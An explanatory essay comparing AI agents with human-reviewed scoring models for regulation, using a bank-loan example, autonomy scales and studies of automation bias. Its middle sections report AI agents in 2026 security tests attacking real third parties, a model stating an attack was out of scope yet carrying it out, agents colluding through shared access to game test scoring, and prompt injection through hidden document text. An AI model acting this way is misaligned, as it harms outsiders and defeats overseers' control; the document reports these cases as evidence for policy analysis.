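# How regulators treat AI agents that act on their own and scoring models whose outputs people review

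## Scoring models and AI agents: what each does and where a person steps in

A scoring model turns data about a case into an estimate, a rank or a recommendation, and takes no further action itself. Lenders use such models to estimate which borrowers will fail to repay, and hospitals use them to flag patients who may be getting worse. When a person treats the output as advice and makes the decision, the arrangement is called decision support. An AI agent pursues a goal over several steps and acts on other systems through tools (software that lets it search a database, send a message or move money). It takes some or all of those steps without a person's approval.

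Many of the rules that govern AI in lending, medicine and trading were written before agents were widely used, so regulators have to decide whether an agent is a scoring model with extra software attached or something that needs its own rules. The term "agent" has no settled meaning, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists five working traits, none of which a scoring model needs: an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, calls outside tools, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes something outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results.

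### One loan, handled two ways

Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan of 20,000 dollars.

In version A, the bank feeds the applicant's income and credit history into a scoring model, which returns a probability of default of, say, 6%. An underwriter, the employee who decides on credit, reads that number along with the rest of the file and approves or refuses the loan. If the loan is approved, other staff handle the contract and the payment.

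In version B, the bank hands the whole job to an agent. The agent may use the same scoring model and get the same 6% default probability, but the rest of the process is different.

| Step in version B | Approve beforehand | Watch as it happens | Audit afterwards | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Collects bank statements | Employee confirms which accounts the agent may read | Alert if it tries to open others | Access logs | The bank can delete the data, but the agent has already read it |
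| 2. Asks for missing papers | Employee reads the message before it goes out | Supervisor sees the correspondence live | Sample of messages | Low: a second message corrects the first |
| 3. Obtains the score | Employee checks the inputs, such as monthly income | Alert on odd inputs | Compare scores with later defaults | Low: run the model again |
| 4. Decides | Underwriter signs off | Supervisor can put a decision on hold | Sample of approvals and refusals | Low until the applicant hears of it |
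| 5. Sends the contract | Employee checks the amount and rate | Short delay in which someone can stop it | Compare contracts with decisions | High once both sides have signed |
| 6. Pays out | Employee releases the money | Short delay in which someone can stop it | Match payments to contracts | High: the bank must get the money back from the borrower |

The "approve" column describes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. The "watch" column describes a human on the loop, who monitors the system as it acts and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. An auditor is neither, because audits take place after the loans have been paid out, but an audit of a few hundred loans can reveal a pattern that nobody would notice in one.

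Where a bank places a check matters as much as whether it has one. In version B, a refusal ends the process at step 4, with no contract and no payment. If the bank requires approval only at step 6, that check protects its money, but only auditors can catch wrongful refusals.

### What separates the two versions

The clearest difference is that a scoring model produces an estimate, while an agent takes action. If a model underestimates a borrower's probability of default, the bank loses no money until someone makes a loan based on that estimate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, similarly distinguishes chatbots, which often cause harm when a person acts on their output, from agents, which can cause harm directly.

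Version B also has six steps, and a mistake in an early step affects the later ones. For example, if the agent counts transfers between the applicant's own accounts as income, the scoring model works properly but uses the wrong income figure. The decision, the contract and the payment then all depend on that figure, and no underwriter reads the file in between.

The two systems also differ in permission scope, meaning the data, tools and actions that the bank technically lets each one use. The model in version A needs one set of figures, while the agent in version B needs bank statements, a channel to the applicant, the power to issue contracts and a connection to the payment system. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call this "agency" and distinguish it from autonomy, which they define as how far developers design an agent to run without its user. In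 one of their examples, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and very little agency. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, accept the distinction but argue that in regulated work the two constrain each other, so the less chance a person has to correct mistakes, the less the agent should be able to access or do.

Safin and Balta treat reversibility, meaning whether someone can undo an action and how hard that is, as a property of the action itself, regardless of who authorised it. A payout is no easier to recover because an underwriter signed it off. Their class of actions that are hardest to undo includes payments, final submissions and changes to authoritative records. Drafts and pending records are one class lower. A bank can therefore have the agent create a pending payment that goes out only when a separate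 step releases it.

The last difference is when the person steps in. A checkpoint stops the process at the same step every time, however good the agent's work looks. With escalation, the agent stops only when it judges that it should not go on, for instance because two payslips don't match. Escalation saves a great deal of labour but depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming post and send each item to the right department. The designers considered having an expert confirm every dispatch, but dropped that checkpoint as the sorting grew more accurate and sent only low-confidence items to a person.

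### Cases in between

Because these features vary separately, real systems combine them in ways that fit neither version. Upstart (2026), an American lending marketplace that works with more than 100 banks and credit unions, reported that 91% of its loans were fully automated in the second quarter of the year. A personal loan counts as fully automated if no one at Upstart had to be involved between the borrower's first rate request and the final funding. For car loans and home equity lines, the measure covers only the steps up to approval, because local requirements and outside dependencies require a person to act before the money moves.

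A process like that need not contain an agent. Ordinary software can compare a score with a cut-off and trigger the next fixed step, so the applicant gets a decision that no employee looked at, as in version B. The absence of a person and the presence of an agent are separate features of a system, and a rule aimed at one can easily miss the other.

TD (2026), the Canadian bank, has the opposite mixture, an agent that carries out many steps but doesn't make the decision. For mortgages and home equity lines, it classifies the client's documents, calculates income, checks the figures against some of the bank's policy requirements, looks for discrepancies and writes a memo for the underwriter. By the bank's own early figures, this cut the work from an average of 15 hours to under three minutes. The underwriter has the same role as in version A, except that the agent has already calculated the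 income and chosen what goes in the memo. TD plans to introduce agents at every stage from the client's documents to the release of funds. How close that comes to version B depends on how many human approvals the bank keeps.

Developers can also build an agent that asks for approval before every step. Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, does this by default, but users can turn the approvals off, and many do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while the share passed 40% among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. With the same product, they had moved from approving steps in advance (in the loop) to monitoring the agent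 and intervening when needed (on the loop). These users are programmers, not loan officers, but a regulator who inspects only a system's default setting could still misjudge how people use it.

The same research offers a rough picture of agents in general. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent), 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic used its own model to classify the calls, and almost half came from software engineering. I would also be cautious about applying the 0.8% figure to lending.

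The agent in version B might make forty calls to read statements and check documents and one call to pay out $20,000, so counting calls would make its actions look almost entirely reversible.

### A scale built on the user's role

Engineers have sorted automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, and cites the levels of driving automation as a scale that became a basis for regulation. For agents, it adopts the five levels proposed by Feng and colleagues. Staufer and colleagues also adopt these levels, and Safin and Balta do so with some changes. Each level is named for the role left to the user.

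| Level and user's role | Who plans and acts | What the user can do | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user, with help on request | Control everything | Underwriter asks the agent to summarise one bank statement |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan, take over any task | Underwriter checks income while the agent chases a missing payslip |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, which seeks the user's views | Comment, pause, request changes | Agent asks how to treat irregular freelance income, then carries on |
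| 4. Approver | The agent | Respond when the agent is stuck or needs sign-off | Agent does everything but waits for a yes before paying out |
| 5. Observer | The agent | Read the logs, switch the agent off | Agent pays out and the underwriter can read about it |

Version A does not strictly belong on this scale, because a scoring model takes no actions, but the underwriter's position is closest to the operator's. Version B is at level 5 with no approvals, and requiring one sign-off before the payout lowers it to level 4, even with the same model and tools. Feng and colleagues mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, and that a very capable agent can still run at a low level if its developers make it consult the user before each action.

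*Consultant* here is the human's role, but a rival scale collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) has a level called "AI as a consultant", where the machine contributes only when a person calls on it. The observer also has less control than the name may suggest. Feng and colleagues define level 5 so that the user cannot give input or change the agent's course, and can only use an emergency switch that stops everything. A supervisor who can halt all of the bank's lending but cannot hold back one doubtful loan is barely a human on the loop. Safin and Balta loosen the definition so that their observer can intervene.

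The term "user" is also ambiguous. Feng and colleagues use it for whoever makes the initial request, which may be a person or another AI system. In version B that could well be the applicant, who fills in a web form and later signs the contract. Neither step gives the applicant oversight of the bank's decision. A regulator counts only the involvement of someone at the bank with the authority to change the outcome.

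A product can also operate at different levels. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms for building agents typically operate at levels 1 to 2 while staff design the workflow, but the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5, triggered by an event such as a new email. Similarly, employees would spend weeks configuring Version B, and then each application would start it automatically.

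Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Their proposed test starts the agent on a set of tasks with no human help and adds help until it succeeds often enough. But this test seems to measure capability, which their own argument separates from autonomy. An agent that can finish every task alone would be rated level 5 even if its developers had built it to stop and ask.

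### What turns on the difference

The bank's choice between the two versions can determine whether a rule applies. Data protection law has special provisions for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Version B may trigger them, while version A may avoid them if the underwriter really reviews each case. A separate body of research examines how often this happens. US bank guidance on models does not cover agents. Under the EU AI Act, the choice initially matters much less. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act has no legal category of "agent", and that an agent that assesses creditworthiness counts as high-risk because of that purpose. They argue that a provider should begin by listing what its agent does, which systems and data it reaches, and whom it affects.

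The duties change as well. For version A, a supervisor mostly wants to know whether the estimates match later outcomes and whether the underwriter understands them. Version B contains the same model, so the supervisor asks those questions again, and also asks which accounts the agent can reach, who can stop a payment and whether anyone could reconstruct what happened from the logs.

When a loan goes wrong in version A, an underwriter employed by the bank made the decision. In version B, no person decided on that loan. The bank chose to deploy the agent, but a software company may have built the platform and a third firm may have supplied the underlying AI model. Staufer and colleagues describe such agents as a joint product of the platform and the business using it, neither of which fully controls or sees what the other contributed. *Levels of Autonomy*, a paper on liability law, proposes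 using a scale of autonomy to assign responsibility. It borrows from the law on self-driving vehicles, where the same problem arises once the person in the driver's seat is no longer driving.

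## The arguments for treating autonomous action as a separate risk

Six arguments support separate rules for AI agents. Several of them concern something other than autonomy, such as speed or access, and a regulator who confuses these with autonomy will write a rule that addresses the wrong risk. Much of the evidence comes from 2026, when agents under test attacked real computer systems. Those agents were solving security puzzles, so applying the lessons to bank lending requires some care.

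### Acting before anyone has judged

In version A of the loan example, the underwriter can question the 6% before the bank acts on it, but in version B no one sees the decision until the loan has been refused or paid out.

This matters less when an action can still be reversed, such as a pending payment that a person has time to judge. The argument therefore supports a pause before actions that are hard to undo, a much narrower measure than special treatment for everything an agent does.

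An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gives reason to doubt that a bank could leave the judging to the agent itself. In July 2026, agents in AISI's security tests went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to attack a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to AISI (2026).

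Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the episode in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its progress, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. After about four of these, the model usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they also said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on wording, because a simpler question about whether the maintainer was real showed a clear gap between what models said and did in only three of them.

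The best reason for treating agents differently seems to be that an agent may give good answers about what it should do and then do something else. A bank can test a scoring model by its answers alone, but it has to test an agent's actions as well.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. The conditions were unusual, however, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off some safeguards. According to Cyber Daily, AISI also said that it had set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. A lender would not switch off safeguards on purpose, but it could easily give an agent an impossible task, such as completing a file when the missing payslip doesn't exist.

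### Errors over many steps

An error rate that looks excellent for a single estimate can be poor for a long chain of actions. If each step of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*. With 99% success per step, 12 steps all succeed about 89% of the time and 50 steps about 61%.

The calculation is rough, because real errors tend to cluster. If an agent gets every step wrong for the 1% of applicants with unusual incomes and every step right for everyone else, each step still has a 99% success rate, but 99% of 50-step applications go through without a mistake. The bank then has a different problem, because all the errors fall on the same kind of applicant. Agents can also correct themselves. If an agent catches and repairs half of its mistakes, its success rate per step rises to 99.5%, and the share of 50-step applications completed without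 a remaining mistake rises from 61% to 78%.

Measuring how long a task agents can manage shows the pattern better. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the latest results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Their main measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

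These figures can support either side. If the chance of failure were the same for every hour of work, an agent with a one-hour horizon would have a 50% chance of failing in each hour, and one with a 27-hour horizon would have a chance of about 2.5%. On that assumption, agents have become far more reliable. But no lender would accept an agent that fails half the time, and on the same assumption a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks of about 23 minutes. People also give agents longer jobs as the agents improve, which offsets some of the gain in reliability.

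The assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises as tasks lengthen from two minutes to thirty, but rises steadily outside that range. The horizons are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time hardly changed.

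Everyday work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from METR's chart with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. METR's own update included tasks that call for judgement, and its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, Newsroom America, 2026).

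In lending, software can check whether an agent added up twelve months of income correctly, but predicting whether a freelancer's income will last requires judgement. A supervisor would learn more from knowing which steps nobody checks than from knowing how many steps the agent takes.

### Speed and volume

An agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. A simple formula gives the expected cost:

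expected loss before a stop = actions per hour × error rate × loss per error × hours to detection

In an invented example, an agent completes 200 loans an hour, gets 1% of them wrong, loses $5,000 on each error and runs for 6 hours before someone spots the problem. The expected loss is 200 × 0.01 × $5,000 × 6, or $60,000.

In those six hours the agent handles 1,200 loans and makes 12 errors. An underwriter with the same error rate who handled two loans an hour would also make 12 errors, but over 600 hours, or about 15 working weeks. The agent is no worse per loan, but the bank has much less time to notice the first error before the twelfth. If the bank could detect the problem in ten minutes, the expected loss would fall to about $1,700.

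Averages can also hide the worst case. If a change in the format of bank statements made the agent misread every file, the error rate would rise from 1% to 100%, and six hours of errors would cost $6 million.

The 2026 incidents suggest that detection can be slow even among people who study AI risk professionally. The unsanctioned activity in AISI's tests ran from 25 to 28 July, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper quoted by the software developer Willison. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, so ordinary security monitoring caught the problem.

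Anthropic took longer to find a separate group of incidents. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth happened in January, but the company found it only in August, in a set of transcripts that the first scan had missed. Losses don't necessarily keep growing during such a delay, because a test run ends, but nobody can start repairing the damage until they know about it.

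### Permitted steps and forbidden sequences

Suppose the bank lets its agent approve loans of up to $10,000 without a signature. Someone applies for $20,000, and the agent, told to clear applications quickly, grants two loans of $10,000. Each loan is within the limit, but together they bypass it. An employee reviewing the approvals one at a time might also miss this, so human review of every step would not fully solve the problem.

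Something similar happened on a much larger scale in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a security test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were exchanging messages using access they had for an ordinary purpose. Around 700 of them joined the attack. The problem came from how the agents combined that access with other things they could do.

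Banks have long faced this problem with human staff. They cap the total that one customer can borrow, and they don't let the same employee approve a loan and release the money. Both controls would work on an agent, but someone has to anticipate a combination of actions to write a control against it. An agent that tries many routes to its goal may find a combination that nobody thought of.

### What an attacker or a mistake can reach

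A forged payslip can mislead a scoring model about one applicant. An agent that reads the same document might also follow instructions hidden in the text, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The attacker's gain then depends on the agent's permissions. If the agent can open other customers' files or issue payments, one document may be enough for the attacker to obtain those files or trigger payments.

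An operator's mistake can spread in the same way. In the four incidents that Anthropic described, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them to the open internet. The same fault would probably have had no effect if the models had only produced scores.

This argument concerns access more than autonomy, since even an agent that waits for approval before every step endangers privacy if it can read the whole customer database. AISI concluded from its incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. A bank that followed this principle would remove any access the agent didn't need, and a regulator could require that of all software without deciding which products count as agents.

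### Agents that work with other agents

Together, the Hugging Face agents did things that none could have done alone. METR found that some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the group. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The counts are approximate because some of the activity is missing from the data and the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

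Teams of agents can also fail because none of them takes charge of a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running the same model.

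The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the team, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 it was only about one point lower. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at three points, so a good result on one task is little evidence of a good result on another.

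Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients and to try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, those three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, although the link was much weaker for the recommender. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to give one agent authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write down what safety required. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks were designed to force a choice between safety and cost.

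A bank could easily recreate this arrangement by giving each of the six steps in version B to a different agent. The agent drafting the contract would copy the approved amount correctly, but no agent would check whether the loan made sense.

But the single agent in the experiment also worked without human approval, and it did better than the team, so the difference came from how the researchers divided the work. This result supports rules about teams of agents, and only indirectly supports rules about autonomy.

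### The case against a separate category

The main objection is that a system's potential harm matters more than its autonomy. An agent that books meeting rooms without supervision can do little damage, while a scoring model can do a great deal even if a person approves every decision. Suppose a model understates the chance of default by one percentage point across 50,000 loans of $20,000 each. The bank can expect about 500 more defaults than it planned for, on loans totaling $10 million, even though an underwriter approved every loan. On this view, a regulator should first ask what could go wrong and how badly, and treat autonomy as one factor among several. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has declined to create a separate category for agents.

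Software doesn't have to be sophisticated to cause harm, either. The loss formula contains no term for intelligence or planning, so a short script that pays 200 wrong invoices an hour causes the same loss as an advanced agent that does so. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of a fault in conventional trading software. A rule that applied only to AI agents would not have covered that software, while limits on the speed and size of transactions would apply to both conventional software and AI agents.

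Existing risk categories also cover many of the risks of autonomous action. A payment to the wrong account is an operational failure whether a clerk, a script or an agent sends it. Prompt injection is a security problem, and a fault in a supplier's platform falls under the rules for outside vendors. A new category could duplicate all of these, and banks might spend their effort deciding which rulebook applies.

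That objection is weakest where risks fall between the categories. In version B, one team at the bank might validate the scoring model, another might approve the agent's access, and a third might vet the supplier. All three could do their jobs properly without anyone testing the whole process from application to payout. Srinivasan and colleagues found much the same failure among their coding agents. The AISI replays suggest another gap, since a bank that checks only the quality of an agent's answers could approve a system whose actions contradict them. Both problems call for tests of the complete agent at work. A supervisor could demand such tests under existing rules, but would have to ask for them explicitly.

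A separate category for agents also encourages suppliers to relabel their products. If agents face stricter rules, a supplier can add an approval button and sell the same product as decision support, even though the employee who presses it may have only 18 seconds to review each loan. If the rules for agents are lighter, suppliers will call ordinary scripts agents. Because autonomy is a matter of degree, products will cluster on the favourable side of any line a regulator draws.

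As the approval button shows, the case for separate rules assumes that a person who reviews an output will catch at least some of the errors. If the underwriter in version A approves whatever the score suggests, the time between the estimate and the loan only delays any mistake.

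## How well people review algorithmic recommendations

People who review a machine's output can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the output even when it is wrong, as when an underwriter approves a borrower whom the model has wrongly scored as safe. An underwriter who turns away a good borrower because the score looks too favourable shows algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Researchers have measured both, mostly in medicine, where it is usually possible to find out the right answer later.

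### Experts given wrong advice

In the 2023 study *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they were told was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The system suggested the right category for the first ten, which gave them reason to trust it, and the wrong one for 12 of the remaining 40.

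| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the effect in hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, points out that the researchers simulated the AI, that it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. Also, nobody read the images without a suggestion, so the drop includes both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice.

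Later studies also found that reviewers defer to wrong recommendations, but to varying degrees. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a 2025 experiment in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans. On some of the scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI.

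A missing warning can mislead people as well. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers that the AI failed to flag fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is relevant to any agent that escalates only uncertain cases, because staff may assume that the cases it doesn't escalate are fine.

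People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult ChatGPT's unaltered advice on six written cases, while the other half got advice with deliberate errors in three of them. The second group scored 14 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

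Guidance more specific than training did help in a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Half of them saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

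Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. This suggests the machine may not be the main cause of reviewers' mistakes. If it isn't, asking a colleague to sign off after reading the first underwriter's opinion has much the same weakness as asking an underwriter to sign off on a score.

### Bankers who ignored good advice

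The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran the experiment closest to the loan example. In the summer of 2023, it had 1,411 banking and human-resources professionals in Italy and Germany choose between applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The centre's full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, followed in 2025.

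The applicants were 528 members of the public who had played a game some months before. In the lending version, each received a loan worth about €4.30, which was then tripled, and decided how much to pay back. Bankers earned more if they chose an applicant who had paid back a lot.

The researchers then trained models to predict how the applicants had behaved. A "generic" model used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and mildly favoured Germans. A "fair" model left both out. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with grades from the generic model, grades from the fair model, or no AI. The researchers told people which model they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

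The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, but didn't follow either very closely. When one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI.

This weak influence still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model led them to favour men and disfavour Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But that would do little to reassure a regulator worried about discrimination, because the reviewers took on the advice's bias even though they rejected much of the advice.

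The game's stakes were only a few euros, far lower than those of a mortgage, and some participants questioned the choice of applicant characteristics and the format of the advice. A hiring experiment at the University of Washington also had a different result. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, a report in a human-resources trade outlet, participants picking three of five candidates to interview reproduced the bias of the AI's suggestions. A bank would have to measure for itself how much its own staff rely on a score.

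### Whether two are better than one

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. These figures are in Hedges' *g*, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that accuracy scores and error counts can be averaged together.

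When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone, but when the AI did better, adding people produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

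This is a problem for version A of the loan, because a bank usually buys a scoring model that it expects to predict default better than its underwriters do, and giving humans the final say tended to lower accuracy under those conditions. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. However, the results varied greatly between experiments, and they measure only average performance. An underwriter might slightly reduce overall accuracy but still stop a loan based on a data-entry error, such as an extra zero in the income field.

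More recent evidence includes clear successes. Sánchez reports that in MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women, radiologists supported by AI had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a 2026 trial, general cardiologists reported clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of the model's responses. They usually spotted the fabrications, and doctors working with the model made fewer errors overall. In a less encouraging trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

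Sánchez's explanation, which is plausible but untested, is that review works when checking takes little work. A radiologist can look again at a patch of an image that the AI has marked, but checking a whole diagnosis takes nearly as much work as making one. Reviewing a loan file involves both kinds of task. An underwriter can compare the stated income with the payslips in a minute, but no document in the file shows whether 6% is the right probability of default.

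### What a reviewer needs

Reviewers' most obvious need is time, but they have many cases and a tight schedule, according to *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), from the University of Michigan's Ford School of Public Policy. Ben Green, a professor there, used Gmail's spam protection as an example of oversight that can fail.

Reviewers also need information that a single case can't supply. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis-warning model before anyone had evaluated it independently. According to Sánchez, researchers who later checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had been seeing its alerts one patient at a time, which couldn't show them these error rates. Underwriters also see one case at a time, and for them a default may come years after the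 decision. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they got no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right.

Reviewers' competence helps, as the mammography and aneurysm results suggest, but using AI may reduce it. At four Polish centres, 19 experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes over those months could explain the fall. Even so, a lender would be unwise to rely for ten years on underwriters as a safeguard if they stopped assessing credit themselves in the first year.

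Reviewers also need more than formal authority to override an AI. In follow-up interviews after the European experiment, 13 volunteers described their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The incentive to disagree is perhaps the hardest to arrange. An underwriter who wrongly overrides a score is visibly at fault, while one who follows a bad score can blame the model. Similarly, Sánchez notes that doctors may be liable in court for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a correct one.

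Combining separate human and machine judgments avoids some of these problems. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses by people and machines. Mixed groups were the most accurate because people and machines made different mistakes, which partly cancelled out. A bank could apply this by having the underwriter write down a view of the applicant before seeing the score.

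### Green's case against oversight rules

In 2022 Green surveyed 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people can't do the job these policies give them. Green also argued that, because the policies assume people can, they lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial systems without fixing them, give the public a false sense of security, and mean that agencies and their suppliers can dodge responsibility for the harm. Green wanted to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution, which would have to justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

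Some writers accept the evidence but draw a milder conclusion. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* agrees that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, but treats this as a problem with how oversight is designed. An article in The Parliament Magazine objects that the EU AI Act assumes that systems are built so that oversight will be effective, and calls for mandatory tests. Article 14 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of automation bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier discuss in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. However, the doctors in Pakistan had taken a course in evaluating AI output and still followed bad advice.

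The screening and cardiology trials weaken Green's first claim, because they show that some experts can oversee some systems. The second claim still holds where nobody has measured how well the review works. If a bank tells its supervisor only that an underwriter must approve every loan, the supervisor doesn't know how many bad loans the review stops.

### Approving what an agent does

An agent that asks permission for each step makes far more requests than a scoring model produces scores, and most of the requests are trivial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. That rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 1% were wrong. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. This suggests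 that they pay more attention to a few large questions than to many small ones, although people also reject harmless plans that they simply don't like.

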